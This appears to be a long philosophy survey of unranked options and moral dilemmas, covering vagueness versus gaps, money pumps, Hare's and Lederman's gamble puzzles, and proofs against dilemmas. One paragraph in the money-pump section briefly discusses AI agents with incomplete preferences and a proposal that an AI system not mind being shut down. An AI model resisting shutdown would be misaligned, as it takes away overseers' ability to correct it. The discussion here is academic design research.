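Vagueness can explain this. In the matching pattern, every sharpening that makes leaving better for a 48 per cent crossing also makes it better for a 52 per cent one, while a sharpening with its line at 50 makes it better only at 52. So at 52 per cent, leaving is closer to being better than staying. Broome calls this rule "greatervaluation". It gives an order without measuring anything, because the order depends on whether the sharpenings that favour one version include all those that favour the other, not on how many there are.

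In the gap pattern, leaving at 48 per cent and leaving at 52 per cent are both definitely neither better nor worse than staying. So the steady progress we seem to notice would stop at 40 per cent and resume at 60.

Broome admits that this is inconclusive, because things can come in degrees for reasons unrelated to vagueness. Some definitely red things, for example, are redder than others. Someone who believes in a gap could measure how close leaving is to being better by how much safer the crossing would still have to become. The crossing needs less improvement at 52 per cent than at 48, so leaving would get closer to being better all the way through the gap. This seems enough to explain the appearance of steady progress, provided that the versions of leaving form a scale.

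In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection *Value Incommensurability*, Chang doubts that hard choices generally come with such scales. A small change to a career may make a new consideration relevant. A pay rise, for example, might make the banker rich enough to influence politics. The new career could then be better in some further respect without being better as a career. Or a change that looks like an improvement may make the whole worse, as an extra detail can spoil a painting. If so, we cannot assume a smooth series of banking careers, each slightly better than the last, to compare with a career in interior design.

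Chang's argument for parity also uses a series of small changes, but Chang replies that one suitable series is enough for that argument, while Broome needs one for every hard case. That seems right if Broome is to show that hard incommensurateness never occurs. But the student's chance of reaching England looks like a smooth scale, so Chang's doubt does little to support the claim that there is a gap in the student's case.

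### Whether stipulation can close the question

Chang's chapter also develops the earlier objection that we may settle borderline cases arbitrarily but not hard comparisons. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can decide to call him bald, and there is nothing more to find out. If we decide to call investment banking a better career than interior design, we still don't know how the two compare. Chang calls this leftover question "resolutional remainder". The objection also applies to vagueness in the world itself. There we would arbitrarily pick one of the exact ways the world might be, and Chang thinks the question about the careers would still be open.

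Constantinescu (2011), in *Value Incomparability and Indeterminacy*, had already replied that a decision seems less arbitrary when more depends on it. In Constantinescu's example, the boss of Jack and Jill, who were sorting the borderline bald Herbert, plans to kill everyone in the "bald" pile. Flipping a coin to sort him now seems appalling, though "bald" is as vague as before. Chang reports Williams's suggestion that we feel uneasy about our own stipulation because we know equally competent people might have made a different one.

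Chang answers that the remainder is not a feeling, because the question stays just as open when someone stipulates an answer confidently and never worries about it. The remainder doesn't require high stakes either. A primary school teacher might arbitrarily declare Timmy's finger painting more beautiful than Tommy's very different one. Hardly anything depends on the answer, but the declaration doesn't settle how the paintings compare. A defender of the vagueness view could say that only evaluative vagueness resists stipulation. Chang objects that vagueness would then explain nothing, because making "better" more exact would leave the question as open as before.

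This last objection seems too strong. Even if stipulation never settles which career is better, vagueness could still explain why a small improvement leaves us hesitating. Stipulation probably doesn't answer the original question about baldness either. It gives "bald" a more exact meaning, but the old meaning still doesn't settle whether Statham is bald. We are satisfied because we rarely need the old meaning, but we do need the old meaning of "better career", because we already wanted to know which career to choose when the word still had that meaning. So Chang's answer may not defeat Constantinescu's appeal to practical importance if that appeal concerns what we use a word for rather than how we feel about using it.

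Chang explains the remainder by saying that the two careers are on a par, so stipulating that one is better cannot settle how they compare. But a stipulation would also fail to settle this if the careers were incomparable or had a hidden ranking. So the remainder, if it is real, is evidence that there is a fact about how the careers compare, but not that they are on a par.

In *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, Elson also defends the vagueness view without relying on the collapsing principle, arguing that it can explain most of the puzzling features of unranked options. According to Chang, part of Elson's case is that we are often in a quandary about how to trade off the components of a value. Chang replies that moral theory ordinarily deals with such quandaries. On her view, people who weigh the parts of justice differently hold rival conceptions of justice, not just different ways of making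 a vague word precise.

This disagreement affects what ideal reflection could settle. If different weightings are rival theories, reflection might show that one is correct, and that the student's choice was difficult but had an answer. But if no argument ruled out any of several weightings, and nothing favoured one over another, it is hard to see how they would differ from sharpenings.

### The argument from ordinary comparatives

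Dorr and colleagues reject the collapsing principle but use a different one to argue against gaps. They hold that, of any two things we can assess for goodness, one is at least as good as the other. Their evidence includes inferences that people make without hesitation. From "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's", we infer that Kyle's paper is better, and from "Taylor's paper is no better than Kyle's", that Kyle's is at least as good. If the papers were incomparable or on a par, the premises would be true and the conclusions false. But the inferences seem correct for papers, dancing and every other subject, including those in which philosophers expect to find gaps.

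Dorr and colleagues argue that nothing else explains these inferences as well. We don't reason this way about every relation. Nobody infers from "My carburettor is not part of your computer" that the computer is part of the carburettor. Dorr and colleagues use conditionals to test the possible objection that people who use "as good as" simply assume the two things are comparable. If someone says "If Ryan's Ferrari broke down, he'd take it to a garage", we can object that Ryan has no Ferrari. But if someone says "Even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, it won't get an A", it would be strange to object that the papers may not be comparable.

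A further argument uses the principle that if one career is good and another is not, the good one is better:

1. Suppose that some legal career is incomparable both with a certain career as a clarinettist and with the same career paying $10 more.
2. If so, we should be able to find a suitable legal career for every other $10 step in a clarinettist's pay.
3. A chain of careers, each incomparable with the next, therefore connects a clarinettist's career that is not good with one that is.
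4. Somewhere in the chain, a career that is not good is next to one that is good, and the two are incomparable.
5. But the good one must be better, so they are not incomparable.

An opponent could say that incomparable pairs never fall on opposite sides of the boundary of "good". But the same argument works for "very good", "extremely good" and "among the best", so the chain would also have to break at each of those boundaries. It is hard to see why a $10 raise should matter so much more there than anywhere else.

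Dorr and colleagues think that apparent gaps are really cases of vagueness. People who sometimes say that a man is neither bald nor not bald aren't contradicting themselves, because they mean that he is not definitely either. When we say that neither of two comedians is funnier and that they aren't equally funny, we may also mean only that none of these is definitely true. Dorr and colleagues note that philosophers who believe in gaps seldom assert them outright and tend to write that we "might claim" or "rationally judge" that neither option is better.

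Dorr and colleagues concede that the inference is less compelling when the premise is "It is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's". The companion paper by Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl, *Consequences of Comparability*, assumes the principle and derives further controversial conclusions. They acknowledge that opponents may treat these conclusions as more reasons to reject the principle, but they find the conclusions less implausible than they first appear.

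A deeper limitation is that the argument concerns the word "better". Logicians call one claim "at least as strong as" another when it entails the other, and many pairs of claims are unranked because neither entails the other. Dorr and colleagues reply that this technical phrase is not a genuine comparative. But a moral philosopher could also introduce a technical phrase, such as "more worth choosing on every reasonable ranking", and claim that this relation should guide the student, which facts about English grammar cannot disprove. So the linguistic argument is good evidence that "better" never leaves options unranked, but weaker evidence that our reasons for acting never do.

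### What ideal reflection would deliver

Suppose the student completes his ideal reflection and his chance of reaching England is 50 per cent. If there is a gap, he reaches a settled verdict that neither course is better and that they are not equally good. If the borderlines match, which course is better remains unsettled. He can know that either one course is better or the two are exactly equal, but there is no fact about which. Showing that all options are comparable would therefore guarantee him a verdict only if the ranking were also exact and reflection could uncover it.

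The difference affects what the student may do. Broome assumes that when only the value of two options matters, we ought to choose one if and only if it is better. It follows that an option is permissible whenever the other is not better. With a gap, both courses are definitely permissible at 50 per cent, and the student can choose either knowing he does no wrong. With matching borderlines, it is definitely true that at least one course is permissible, but each is only borderline permissible, so he could not conclude that the choice is up to him.

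A gap with vague edges would not give him a complete answer in every case either. At 65 per cent, he would know that he may leave, because staying is definitely not better. But it would be unsettled whether he may stay, because it is unsettled whether leaving is better.

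## What unranked options do to sequences of choices and to gambles

If neither of two options is better than the other, it seems we may choose either. This does no harm in a single choice, but someone who makes two such choices in a row can end up definitely worse off than they had to be. Unranked prizes also make it hard to say which of two gambles is better. Broome thinks the problem with sequences of choices is another reason to treat unranked options as vague cases. Other philosophers use gambles to argue that there are no unranked options.

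### The student chooses twice

Suppose someone offers Sartre's student a place on a boat with a 55 per cent chance of reaching England, and he turns it down to stay with his mother. An hour later that place is gone, and he accepts a place on another boat with a 45 per cent chance. Neither crossing is definitely better or definitely worse than staying, so each choice looks permissible. But he ends up with a definitely worse crossing than the one he refused, and he has learned nothing since then that would explain the change.

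This is puzzling if the student's options fall in a gap, because both choices were then definitely permissible, yet together they lost him ten percentage points and gained him nothing.

Vagueness gives a different account. Let a crossing be worth as many points as its percentage chance of success, and let staying be worth anything from 40 to 60 points, depending on how we sharpen "better". On three of the sharpenings, the student's gains and losses are:

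| Value of staying | Staying instead of taking the 55 per cent crossing | Taking the 45 per cent crossing instead of staying | Both choices together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | loses 13 | gains 3 | loses 10 |
| 50 | loses 5 | loses 5 | loses 10 |
| 58 | gains 3 | loses 13 | loses 10 |

His first choice is right only if staying is worth at least 55, and his second only if staying is worth at most 45. These conditions cannot both hold, so he made at least one wrong choice on every sharpening, but neither choice is wrong on every sharpening. It is definitely true that he went wrong somewhere, but there is no fact about where, as with Darryl's longest permissible diversion.

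In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome compares this solution with several that accept a gap and concludes that vagueness solves the puzzle best. One attraction of the vagueness solution is that it needs no special rule about sequences, because the pair of choices is faulty simply because one of the two choices is faulty.

It helps the student less than we might hope, though. When the second boat arrives, he can see that if he goes, he will have made at least one mistake. But he can't infer that going would be the mistake, because the mistake may have been staying. In that case, going now could recover 3 of the 13 points he lost. A hidden ranking would explain the puzzle just as well, since one of the choices would then be wrong, and he couldn't tell which.

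### Whether the loss is a mistake

Chang holds that rationality permits losses of this kind, and that this lets people change direction. For example, someone might turn down a well-paid job in philosophy to become a lawyer, then leave law ten years later for a philosophy job with a lower salary. It would be harsh to call this irrational. If refusing the first job had made the second impermissible, she would have to remain a lawyer until she found a philosophy job that paid at least as much as the one she refused.

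Reversals like hers are probably common. Elson observes in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?* that people who conclude that two homes or careers are incommensurate usually keep agonizing, and may reconsider the choice after making it.

Chang's view is most convincing when a lot happens between the two choices. The lawyer has had ten years of legal work, so her life as a whole is not just a worse version of the one she refused. The student who changes his mind within an hour has gained nothing from the delay. Chang could say that occasional losses like his come with a general freedom to change course, but that would make his loss easier to accept without showing that he had any reason to incur it.

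Rabinowicz can fault the student's pair of choices while still holding that the options are incommensurable. He thinks we may reasonably prefer either of two incommensurable options, so each choice on its own fits some permissible preference. But anyone who prefers staying to a 55 per cent crossing, and prefers a safer crossing to a riskier one, must also prefer staying to a 45 per cent crossing, so no single permissible preference supports both choices.

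Broome criticizes this solution too. One difficulty is that the student might have one permissible preference when the first boat comes and a different one when the second does. To rule this out, we would need to explain why he should keep a preference when another would be just as reasonable, and that is very close to the original puzzle.

Past choices might also matter in their own right. Andersson and Herlitz suggest that when our usual criteria leave options unranked, we could use others, such as how well each option fits our earlier choices. Chang thinks people can create new reasons by committing to an option. On either view, the student could have a reason to keep staying once he has stayed.

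### Money pumps

Someone could make the student lose many times instead of once by charging him a franc whenever he changes his mind. Suppose a franc is too little to affect how staying compares with a 50 per cent crossing. He pays a franc to swap staying for the crossing, another to swap back, and so on. After a hundred swaps he is back where he started but a hundred francs poorer, although each swap seemed permissible. This is called a money pump. People with circular preferences, who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, will pay for every swap because they want it. The student does not want any of his swaps, so the pump works only if he happens to agree each time.

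Whether this is a defect matters to people who think about AI design. The essay *Why Not Subagents?* discusses an agent that prefers whichever pizza it already has, anchovy or mushroom, and so never trades one for the other. One of the essay's writers had argued four years earlier that such an agent need not follow a dominated strategy, one that leaves it worse off than another it could have followed. The essay retracts this and holds that incomplete preferences, which leave some pairs of options unranked, do imply a dominated strategy. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* defends agents with such preferences. It concerns a proposal that an AI system should not mind when it is shut down, which generally requires the system to have no preference between many courses of events that end at different times.

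The student could protect himself by never accepting an option worse than one he has already turned down. Having refused the 55 per cent crossing, he would also refuse the 45 per cent one. The rule would stop the money pump at the second swap, because staying and being two francs poorer is worse than the position he gave up at the first. So people can leave options unranked without letting anyone exploit them, provided they keep track of what they have refused. The drawback is that what they may do now depends on offers that have lapsed. Two students with the same values, offered the same boat, could be permitted different choices because only one of them had turned down a better boat an hour before.

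### Hare's two gambles

With gambles, a similar conflict arises in a single choice. The philosopher Caspar Hare described it in a 2010 paper called "Take the Sugar". Doody (2022), in *Hard Choices Made Harder*, retells the story with two closed boxes, whose contents depend on the toss of a fair coin. One prize is a skiing holiday in the Alps (A) and the other a beach holiday (B), and suppose that you rank neither above the other. A+ and B+ are the same holidays with a little extra money, which is not enough to settle how skiing compares with the beach. You have to choose one of these gambles:

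| | First gamble | Second gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | A | B+ |
| Tails | B | A+ |

If we compare overall prospects, the second gamble is better. Both offer an even chance of skiing and an even chance of the beach, but the second adds money to each. Lederman (2024), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, sets out one of Hare's arguments for this verdict. The argument uses a third gamble, which gives A+ on heads and B+ on tails. This gamble beats the first however the coin lands, and it is exactly as good as the second, since it doesn't matter which side of the coin goes with which holiday. So the second gamble must be better than the first.

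If we compare the gambles one coin result at a time, the second does not seem better. On heads it gives you the improved beach holiday instead of skiing, and on tails it gives you the improved skiing holiday instead of the beach. You don't prefer either improved holiday to the one it replaces. Hare calls the principle behind this reasoning Recognition. It permits you to take either of two options if you have no preference between their outcomes in any state of the world.

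Schoenfield (2014) sides with Recognition. She objects that her opponents oblige us to pick one gamble even when we know that its prize will be no better than the other's. The philosopher Ralf Bader replied that this requirement follows from Stochastic Dominance, one of the most widely accepted principles about risk. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every prize, it gives at least as high a chance of something at least as good as that prize, and for some prize it gives a higher chance. The second gamble dominates the first in this sense. For example, it gives a one-in-two chance of something at least as good as A+, while the first gives none.

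The conflict looks different if the holidays are unranked only because "better" is vague. Suppose a beach holiday is worth 50 points, skiing is worth 40 or 60 depending on the sharpening, and the extra money is worth 1. If skiing is worth 60, the second gamble gives you 9 points less than the first on heads and 11 more on tails. If skiing is worth 40, it gives you 11 more on heads and 9 less on tails. On both sharpenings the second gamble is better by 1 point on average, so it is definitely better, although its prize is not definitely better on either coin result. Schoenfield's objection applies only if there is a gap. It does not apply here, because it is definitely true that one of the two results would bring an improvement.

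Comparing gambles one result at a time can also make strange choices permissible. Hare describes and rejects a theory that lets us use a different sharpening for each coin result. Lederman applies it to a coin toss in which you win a hundred matchsticks on heads and lose one on tails. The theory lets you value a matchstick at 0.001 on heads and at 0.999 on tails. The hundred matchsticks are then worth 0.1 and the one you might lose is worth 0.999, so you may refuse the toss.

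### Marbles and matchsticks

Someone who believes in gaps could accept that the second holiday gamble is better and give up Recognition, but they would still face a harder puzzle. Lederman imagines Mira, who loves marbles and matchsticks for quite different reasons. She has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two marbles for four matchsticks, but she isn't indifferent either. She feels the same about trading two matchsticks for four marbles. In the Hard Game, a coin toss decides which of these two trades she gets. The puzzle is whether she should prefer the game to keeping what she has.

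Three principles lead to a contradiction. Lederman states them both for preferences and for what is better for a person. In the second form they are:

- **Negative Dominance.** One gamble is better than another only if some prize in the first is better than some prize in the second.
- **Unidimensional Expectations.** If the prizes in a gamble differ in only one kind of good, the gamble is exactly as good as getting its average prize for certain.
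- **Independence.** Gamble A is at least as good as gamble B if and only if, for every probability p and every gamble C, a p chance of A and otherwise C is at least as good as a p chance of B and otherwise C.

The second principle is reasonable for Mira because she values each additional marble or matchstick as much as the last and neither likes nor dislikes risk. The derivation goes as follows:

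1. An even chance of winning or losing four matchsticks is exactly as good as what Mira has, since the average change is zero. The same is true of four marbles.
2. By Independence, a four-sided die that gives her an equal chance of each of these four results is also exactly as good as what she has.
3. Now improve the die. When she loses four matchsticks, she also gains four marbles, and when she loses four marbles, she also gains four matchsticks. The improved die is better than what she has.
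4. On two sides of the improved die she gains four marbles, and she either loses four matchsticks or keeps them all. These two sides average out at four marbles gained and two matchsticks lost.
5. On the other two sides she gains four matchsticks, and she either loses four marbles or keeps them all. These average out at four matchsticks gained and two marbles lost.
6. By Unidimensional Expectations and Independence, the improved die is therefore exactly as good as the Hard Game, so the Hard Game is better than what she has.
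7. But neither prize in the Hard Game is better than what she has, so by Negative Dominance the game is not better either.

The argument works equally well if we replace matchsticks and marbles with achievement and happiness, two of the goods that are supposed to make lives impossible to rank.

A defender of gaps could give up Negative Dominance. Lederman finds this hard to accept without an explanation. If Mira were offered either trade on its own, she would have no preference between making it and keeping what she has. It would be odd if her choice became obvious when a coin toss determined which trade she got.

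Someone who thinks the ranking is vague can explain much of this. If matchsticks have a quarter of the weight, gaining four matchsticks for two marbles is worth −0.5, and gaining four marbles for two matchsticks is worth 2.5. If matchsticks have three quarters of the weight, the figures are reversed, and with equal weights each trade is worth 1. The Hard Game is worth 1 on average under all three weightings. So it is definitely true that at least one of its prizes is better than what Mira has, although neither prize is definitely better.

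The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed that an option is permissible only if it is best on at least one way of weighing the goods. With the same figures, this rule lets Mira keep what she has when only one of the trades is available, but not when she could make either, because on every weighting one of the trades is better than keeping what she has. Lederman finds it implausible that adding a second trade should change whether she may keep what she has. Someone who believes in vagueness can answer that the second trade makes it definitely true that something better is available.

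The other main option is to give up Independence. In a separate formal paper, Lederman constructs a consistent theory that rejects Independence but keeps Negative Dominance and Stochastic Dominance. The theory also values a gamble at its average whenever all its prizes are ranked against each other, so it gives a clear answer when heads wins Mira four of each item and tails loses her two of each. It does not require her to value the Hard Game at its average, because she does not rank that game's prizes. But the theory has to reject a step such as the sixth one above, and Lederman would like to know why that step fails. Theories of risk aversion also reject Independence, but they usually allow people to be neutral about risk, as Mira is.

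Doody proves a different impossibility result, that no decision theory for these cases can satisfy all of a handful of plausible constraints. According to Lederman, one principle Doody thinks defenders of incompleteness must reject is "Never Better, Likely Worse", which permits us to refuse a gamble if it never turns out better than the alternative and will probably turn out worse. Lederman adapts the marbles example to make a similar point. Suppose Mira is offered a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of changing nothing, a 20 per cent chance of gaining her nine matchsticks but losing her three marbles, and a 20 per cent chance of gaining her nine marbles but losing her three matchsticks. She could instead have one matchstick and one marble for certain. If she ranks neither trade against that certain gain, the gamble never turns out better and turns out worse 60 per cent of the time. But it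 yields an average of 1.2 of each item, so anyone who goes by averages has to prefer it.

### Two people and one coin

In *Share the Sugar*, Tarsney, Lederman and Spears (2024) bring the conflict into ethics with a coin toss that affects two people. They call two outcomes incomparable when neither is at least as good as the other, so their argument applies to Chang's parity as well as to Raz's incomparability. Let *a* be a particular life as an artist and *b* a particular life as a banker, where neither is better and they are not equally good. Let *a+* be a life as an artist that is slightly better than *a* but still unranked against *b*.

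| | First lottery, heads | First lottery, tails | Second lottery, heads | Second lottery, tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person | *a* | *b* | *a+* | *b* |
| Second person | *b* | *a* | *a* | *b* |

The second lottery seems better because it gives the second person the same even chance of *a* or *b* as the first lottery does, and it improves the first person's prospects by replacing *a* with *a+*. But the first lottery always produces one artist and one banker, while the second produces either two artists or two bankers. If the two lives are unranked, the outcomes of one lottery seem to be unranked against those of the other. The second lottery would then be better than the first even though none of its possible outcomes is better than any of the first lottery's.

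The proof relies on five premises:

- **Negative Dominance.** One lottery is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is at least as good as some possible outcome of the second.
- **Personal Good.** Suppose everyone has the same chance of existing in both lotteries. If, for each person and each possible life, one lottery gives at least as high a chance of a life at least as good as that one, it is at least as good overall. If it also gives someone a higher chance of a life at least as good as some particular life, it is better overall.
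- **Incomparability Transmission.** If two outcomes differ only in that one person has one life in the first and a different life in the second, and those lives are incomparable for that person, the outcomes are incomparable.
- **Small Improvements.** If an outcome is incomparable with two others, we can make it slightly better or slightly worse for one person, and leave it equally good for everyone else, without making it comparable with either.
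- **Richness.** The ranking covers all the outcomes and lotteries the argument needs.

The same reasoning counts against several other kinds of incomparability. Some philosophers think that adding a person can leave the world neither better, nor worse, nor equally good. If *b* stands for never existing, the table becomes an argument against their view.

### What a defender of gaps can give up

The last three premises are hard to reject, so the choice is whether to give up incomparability, Negative Dominance or Personal Good. Tarsney and colleagues disagree about which. Spears takes the result as an argument against incomparability, Lederman rejects Negative Dominance and Tarsney rejects Personal Good.

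Egalitarians have a reason to reject Personal Good. Suppose that in one lottery, two people both get a good life if a coin lands heads and both get a neutral life if it lands tails. In a second lottery, the coin decides which of them gets a slightly better life than the good one in the first lottery and which gets a neutral life. Each person's prospects are better in the second lottery, but only the first guarantees that they end up equal. Another reason to reject Personal Good is doubt about whether a chance of a good life benefits someone who doesn't get one. But neither reason has much to do with unranked values, so a defender of gaps who rejected Personal Good just to escape the proof would seem to be making an exception for convenience.

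Rejecting Negative Dominance is more natural. On one view, overall value is only a summary of how things go for each person, so comparing lotteries by the overall value of their outcomes can overlook what we really care about. Tarsney and colleagues also suggest a weaker principle, that one lottery is better than another only if, however the rankings are admissibly completed, at least one of its possible outcomes is better than at least one of the other's. The second lottery passes this test because its heads outcome is better than either outcome of the first lottery if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and its tails outcome is better than either if *b* is better than *a*.

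People who regard unranked options as vague cases can easily adopt this weaker principle, since the complete rankings it mentions are their sharpenings. People who believe in gaps have more difficulty, because they must explain why a lottery's value should depend on complete rankings when they think every one of those rankings contains comparisons that are not true. The puzzle is therefore harder to solve if unranked options are gaps than if they are vague cases. This supports Broome's preference for vagueness without relying on the collapsing principle or on how closeness to "better" seems to come in degrees.

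Another reason not to blame gaps too quickly is that Personal Good and Negative Dominance can conflict even when every outcome is ranked, if there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Tarsney and colleagues describe a lottery that could create ever larger groups of people, each with a life worth 1 or −1. Everyone who might exist has a two-in-three chance of a good life if they do exist, but the last and largest group always has bad lives, and the total is certain to be −1. A second lottery reverses every sign, so everyone's chance of a good life falls to one in three, but the total is certain to be 1. Personal Good implies that the first lottery is better. If the total measures how good an outcome is, Negative Dominance implies that it is not. So at least one of the principles probably has exceptions whether or not any values are unranked, and the same exceptions might also cover the artist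 and the banker.

These proofs therefore show that anyone who believes some values are unranked must give up one of several attractive principles about risk. They don't directly establish a ranking of any two lives. Someone who kept all the principles and concluded that all lives are ranked still wouldn't have learned whether the artist's life is better than the banker's, or whether the ranking is exact, hidden or vague.

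Lederman doubts that these problems with gambles are even strong evidence about lives. It is easy to say which of two bundles of one-dollar bills is worth more, but it may be impossible to say which of two casino bets is, since that could depend on how people feel about risk. The difficulty with the bets gives us no reason to change our minds about the bundles. In the same way, the goodness of a life depends on the friendship, happiness and achievement in it, not on the chances that came before. If lives have gaps in their ranking, gambles over lives may be harder to rank than we expected. This reply defends the gaps, but Mira still has to decide whether to play the Hard Game.

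## Whether every option can be wrong

If the options open to Sartre's student can't be ranked, he may be free to take either, but in a moral dilemma he would do wrong whatever he chose. Kant, Mill and Sidgwick all denied that this could happen, and later philosophers have tried to prove that it can't. Those who believe in dilemmas reply that the proofs rely on principles we can give up, and they point to the guilt that people like Sophie would feel after choosing as well as they could.

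### What counts as a dilemma

*A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (Sayre-McCord, 2013) defines a genuine dilemma as a situation in which an agent does something morally wrong whichever option she chooses, where "wrong" means that blame or guilt is appropriate. Many painful situations do not meet this definition. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo has condemned Claudio to death and will free him only if Claudio's sister Isabella, a nun, sleeps with him. If one of Isabella's duties is stronger and she can't tell which, she risks doing wrong, but she has a right option. If she can tell, she may still owe something to the person she lets down. For example, someone who misses lunch with a friend to help an accident victim owes the friend an explanation but has done nothing wrong. If morality leaves the choice to Isabella, both options are permissible. Her decision might damage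 her for life in any of these cases, so the damage does not show that she is in a dilemma.

Some philosophers use a weaker definition of a moral dilemma. Lane (2025), in *Why Unavoidable Moral Wrongdoing Is Impossible*, quotes Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who counts a person as being in a dilemma if two moral requirements on them conflict and neither overrides the other. By that definition, a person could be in a dilemma and still do nothing blameworthy. Several arguments for dilemmas show at most that some conflicts fit this weaker definition.

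People can also bring a conflict on themselves by making two promises they know they cannot both keep. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, sets these cases aside because nobody finds it disturbing that one wrong act can make another unavoidable. The dispute is about people who face a conflict through no fault of their own.

### Two proofs that dilemmas are impossible

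"He ought to stay" and "He ought not to stay" do not contradict each other as they stand. The contradictory of the first is "It is not the case that he ought to stay". Sayre-McCord compares "ought" with possibility, since it can be possible for someone to leave a room and also possible for them not to. To get a contradiction, we have to add principles about how "ought" works.

One proof uses the principle that "ought" implies "can". Let O(A) mean that the student ought to do A.

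1. O(stay).
2. O(go).
3. He cannot both stay and go.
4. If O(A) and O(B), then O(A and B). (Philosophers call this the agglomeration principle.)
5. So O(stay and go), from 1, 2 and 4.
6. If O(A), then he can do A.
7. So it is not the case that O(stay and go), from 3 and 6.

Lines 5 and 7 contradict each other. The other proof starts from the same three lines but uses the principle that nothing is both required and forbidden:

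1. O(stay).
2. O(go).
3. He cannot both stay and go.
4. So going necessarily involves not staying, from 3.
5. If doing A necessarily involves doing B, and O(A), then O(B). (This is a version of what logicians call inheritance.)
6. So O(not stay), from 2, 4 and 5.
7. If O(A), then it is not the case that O(not A).
8. So it is not the case that O(not stay), from 1 and 7.

Here lines 6 and 8 contradict each other. Philosophers have mostly argued about the proof from agglomeration, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the other proof is harder to resist. The ban on requiring what is forbidden follows from two principles that seem true by definition: whatever is required is permitted, and whatever is permitted is not forbidden.

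### What defenders of dilemmas give up

Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen reject agglomeration. Williams argues that people who face a conflict think they ought to do each thing but do not think they ought to do both, just as they can do each but not both.

Apart from its intuitive appeal, the main argument for agglomeration is that "ought" seems to work like "necessarily". If A and B are each necessary, then A and B together are necessary. But as McConnell notes, permission does not work this way. A guest may be permitted to take the last slice of cake and permitted to leave it for someone else, but she cannot do both, so she is not permitted to do both. Someone who rejects agglomeration has to say that "ought" is like "may" in this respect.

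The drawback is that we lose inferences we rely on every day. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) repeats an example by John Horty in which Smith's country requires him either to fight in the army or to perform alternative service. As a pacifist, he ought not to fight. We naturally conclude that he ought to perform the alternative service. In standard systems of deontic logic, the logic of "ought", we can reach that conclusion only by first combining his two duties into one.

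Beirlaen's remedy is to allow agglomeration only when the person can fulfil both duties. If Mary has promised to meet one friend at the gym at seven and another at the airport at ten, she ought to meet both. If she promised to meet both at seven, she ought to meet each but has no duty to meet both.

This seems to be what Williams needed, but it can produce absurd duties when combined with the inheritance principle in the second proof. Suppose the student ought to stay. If he stays, he stays or robs a bank, so by inheritance he ought to stay or rob a bank. He also ought to go. He could satisfy both duties by going and robbing a bank, so the restricted rule combines them into one. Since he cannot stay if he goes, he can fulfil the combined duty only by robbing a bank, so by inheritance he ought to rob a bank. Beirlaen's own version of inheritance blocks this last step because it covers only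 what follows by logic, and it is circumstances, not logic, that prevent the student from both staying and going. So a defender of dilemmas who wants to keep some agglomeration must weaken inheritance as well.

E. J. Lemmon instead took dilemmas as counterexamples to "ought implies can". If Lemmon is right and agglomeration is true, the student has a duty to be in France and England at once, and a swimmer who can reach only one of two drowning people has a duty to rescue both. Those who reject the principle need examples that do not involve conflicting duties, or their rejection is only a way of saving dilemmas. Sinnott-Armstrong has done the most to supply them. He argues, for example, that ordinary usage allows us to say that Jones ought to jump over the moon. He thinks that "ought" only suggests "can", as "some of the guests left" suggests that others stayed without strictly implying it.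 Some psychologists have since tested whether ordinary speakers accept the principle. Even if Sinnott-Armstrong is right about the word, it could be a moral truth that nobody has a duty to do the impossible, and the proof would work just as well with that as a premise.

The second proof uses neither agglomeration nor "ought implies can", so none of this helps with it. Lemmon thought that a logic of "ought" without the ban on requiring what is forbidden would contain only truisms and paradoxes. Defenders of dilemmas therefore usually reject inheritance, for which they can give a reason unrelated to dilemmas. A doctor can treat a stabbing victim only if someone has been stabbed. If the doctor ought to treat the victim, inheritance seems to imply that there ought to have been a stabbing. This is a good reason to restrict the principle, but it is less clear that the restriction should cover the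 student, because someone else did the stabbing before the doctor arrived, whereas not staying is part of what the student himself does by going.

Others keep inheritance and deny that whatever is required is permitted. Sayre-McCord cites van Fraassen for the idea that an act can be permissible relative to the considerations that require it, while other considerations forbid it. The student may then be permitted as a son to stay but forbidden as a citizen to do so. But he asked what he ought to do given everything that matters, and even people who don't believe in dilemmas can say that his duties as a son and as a citizen conflict. Sayre-McCord thinks the real question is whether defenders of dilemmas who escape the proofs this way are still talking about duty.

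Ruth Barcan Marcus answered a different charge, that a moral code must be inconsistent if it produces dilemmas. She defined a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which people can obey all of them in every circumstance that arises there. The rules "Never take part in a blood sport" and "Go fox-hunting" are inconsistent because nobody could obey both in any world. A code whose only rule is to keep all promises is consistent, since there could be a world where promises never conflict, even though Mary's two promises for seven o'clock conflict in this one.

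That is a fair defence of the code, but it does not help the person in the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is a defence lawyer who must keep her client's confidences and must also tell the court if the client commits perjury. She could obey both rules if clients never lied under oath, but when one does, she has to break one of them.

### Sophie's three options

The proofs show what someone must give up to believe in dilemmas. Whether we should give that up depends on how strong the evidence for dilemmas is. Sophie's case has seemed the strongest evidence, because her conflict comes from a single duty.

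The usual reply is that someone who can't save both children need only save one or the other. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, extends this reply to every conflict that cannot be resolved. On this view, the conflicting duties are only prima facie, meaning that other considerations can defeat them. All things considered, the only duty is to satisfy one of them.

This reply is harder to defend than the usual comparisons suggest. A donor who can support only one of several charities wrongs none of them, but the charities, unlike Sophie's children, have no particular claim on the person choosing. A father who can reach only one of his two drowning daughters is a better comparison. Few people would accuse him of wrongdoing either, so two equally strong claims do not seem to be enough for a dilemma. Sophie, however, has to name the child whom the guard will kill. If she faces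 a dilemma, it is probably because she must take part in the killing.

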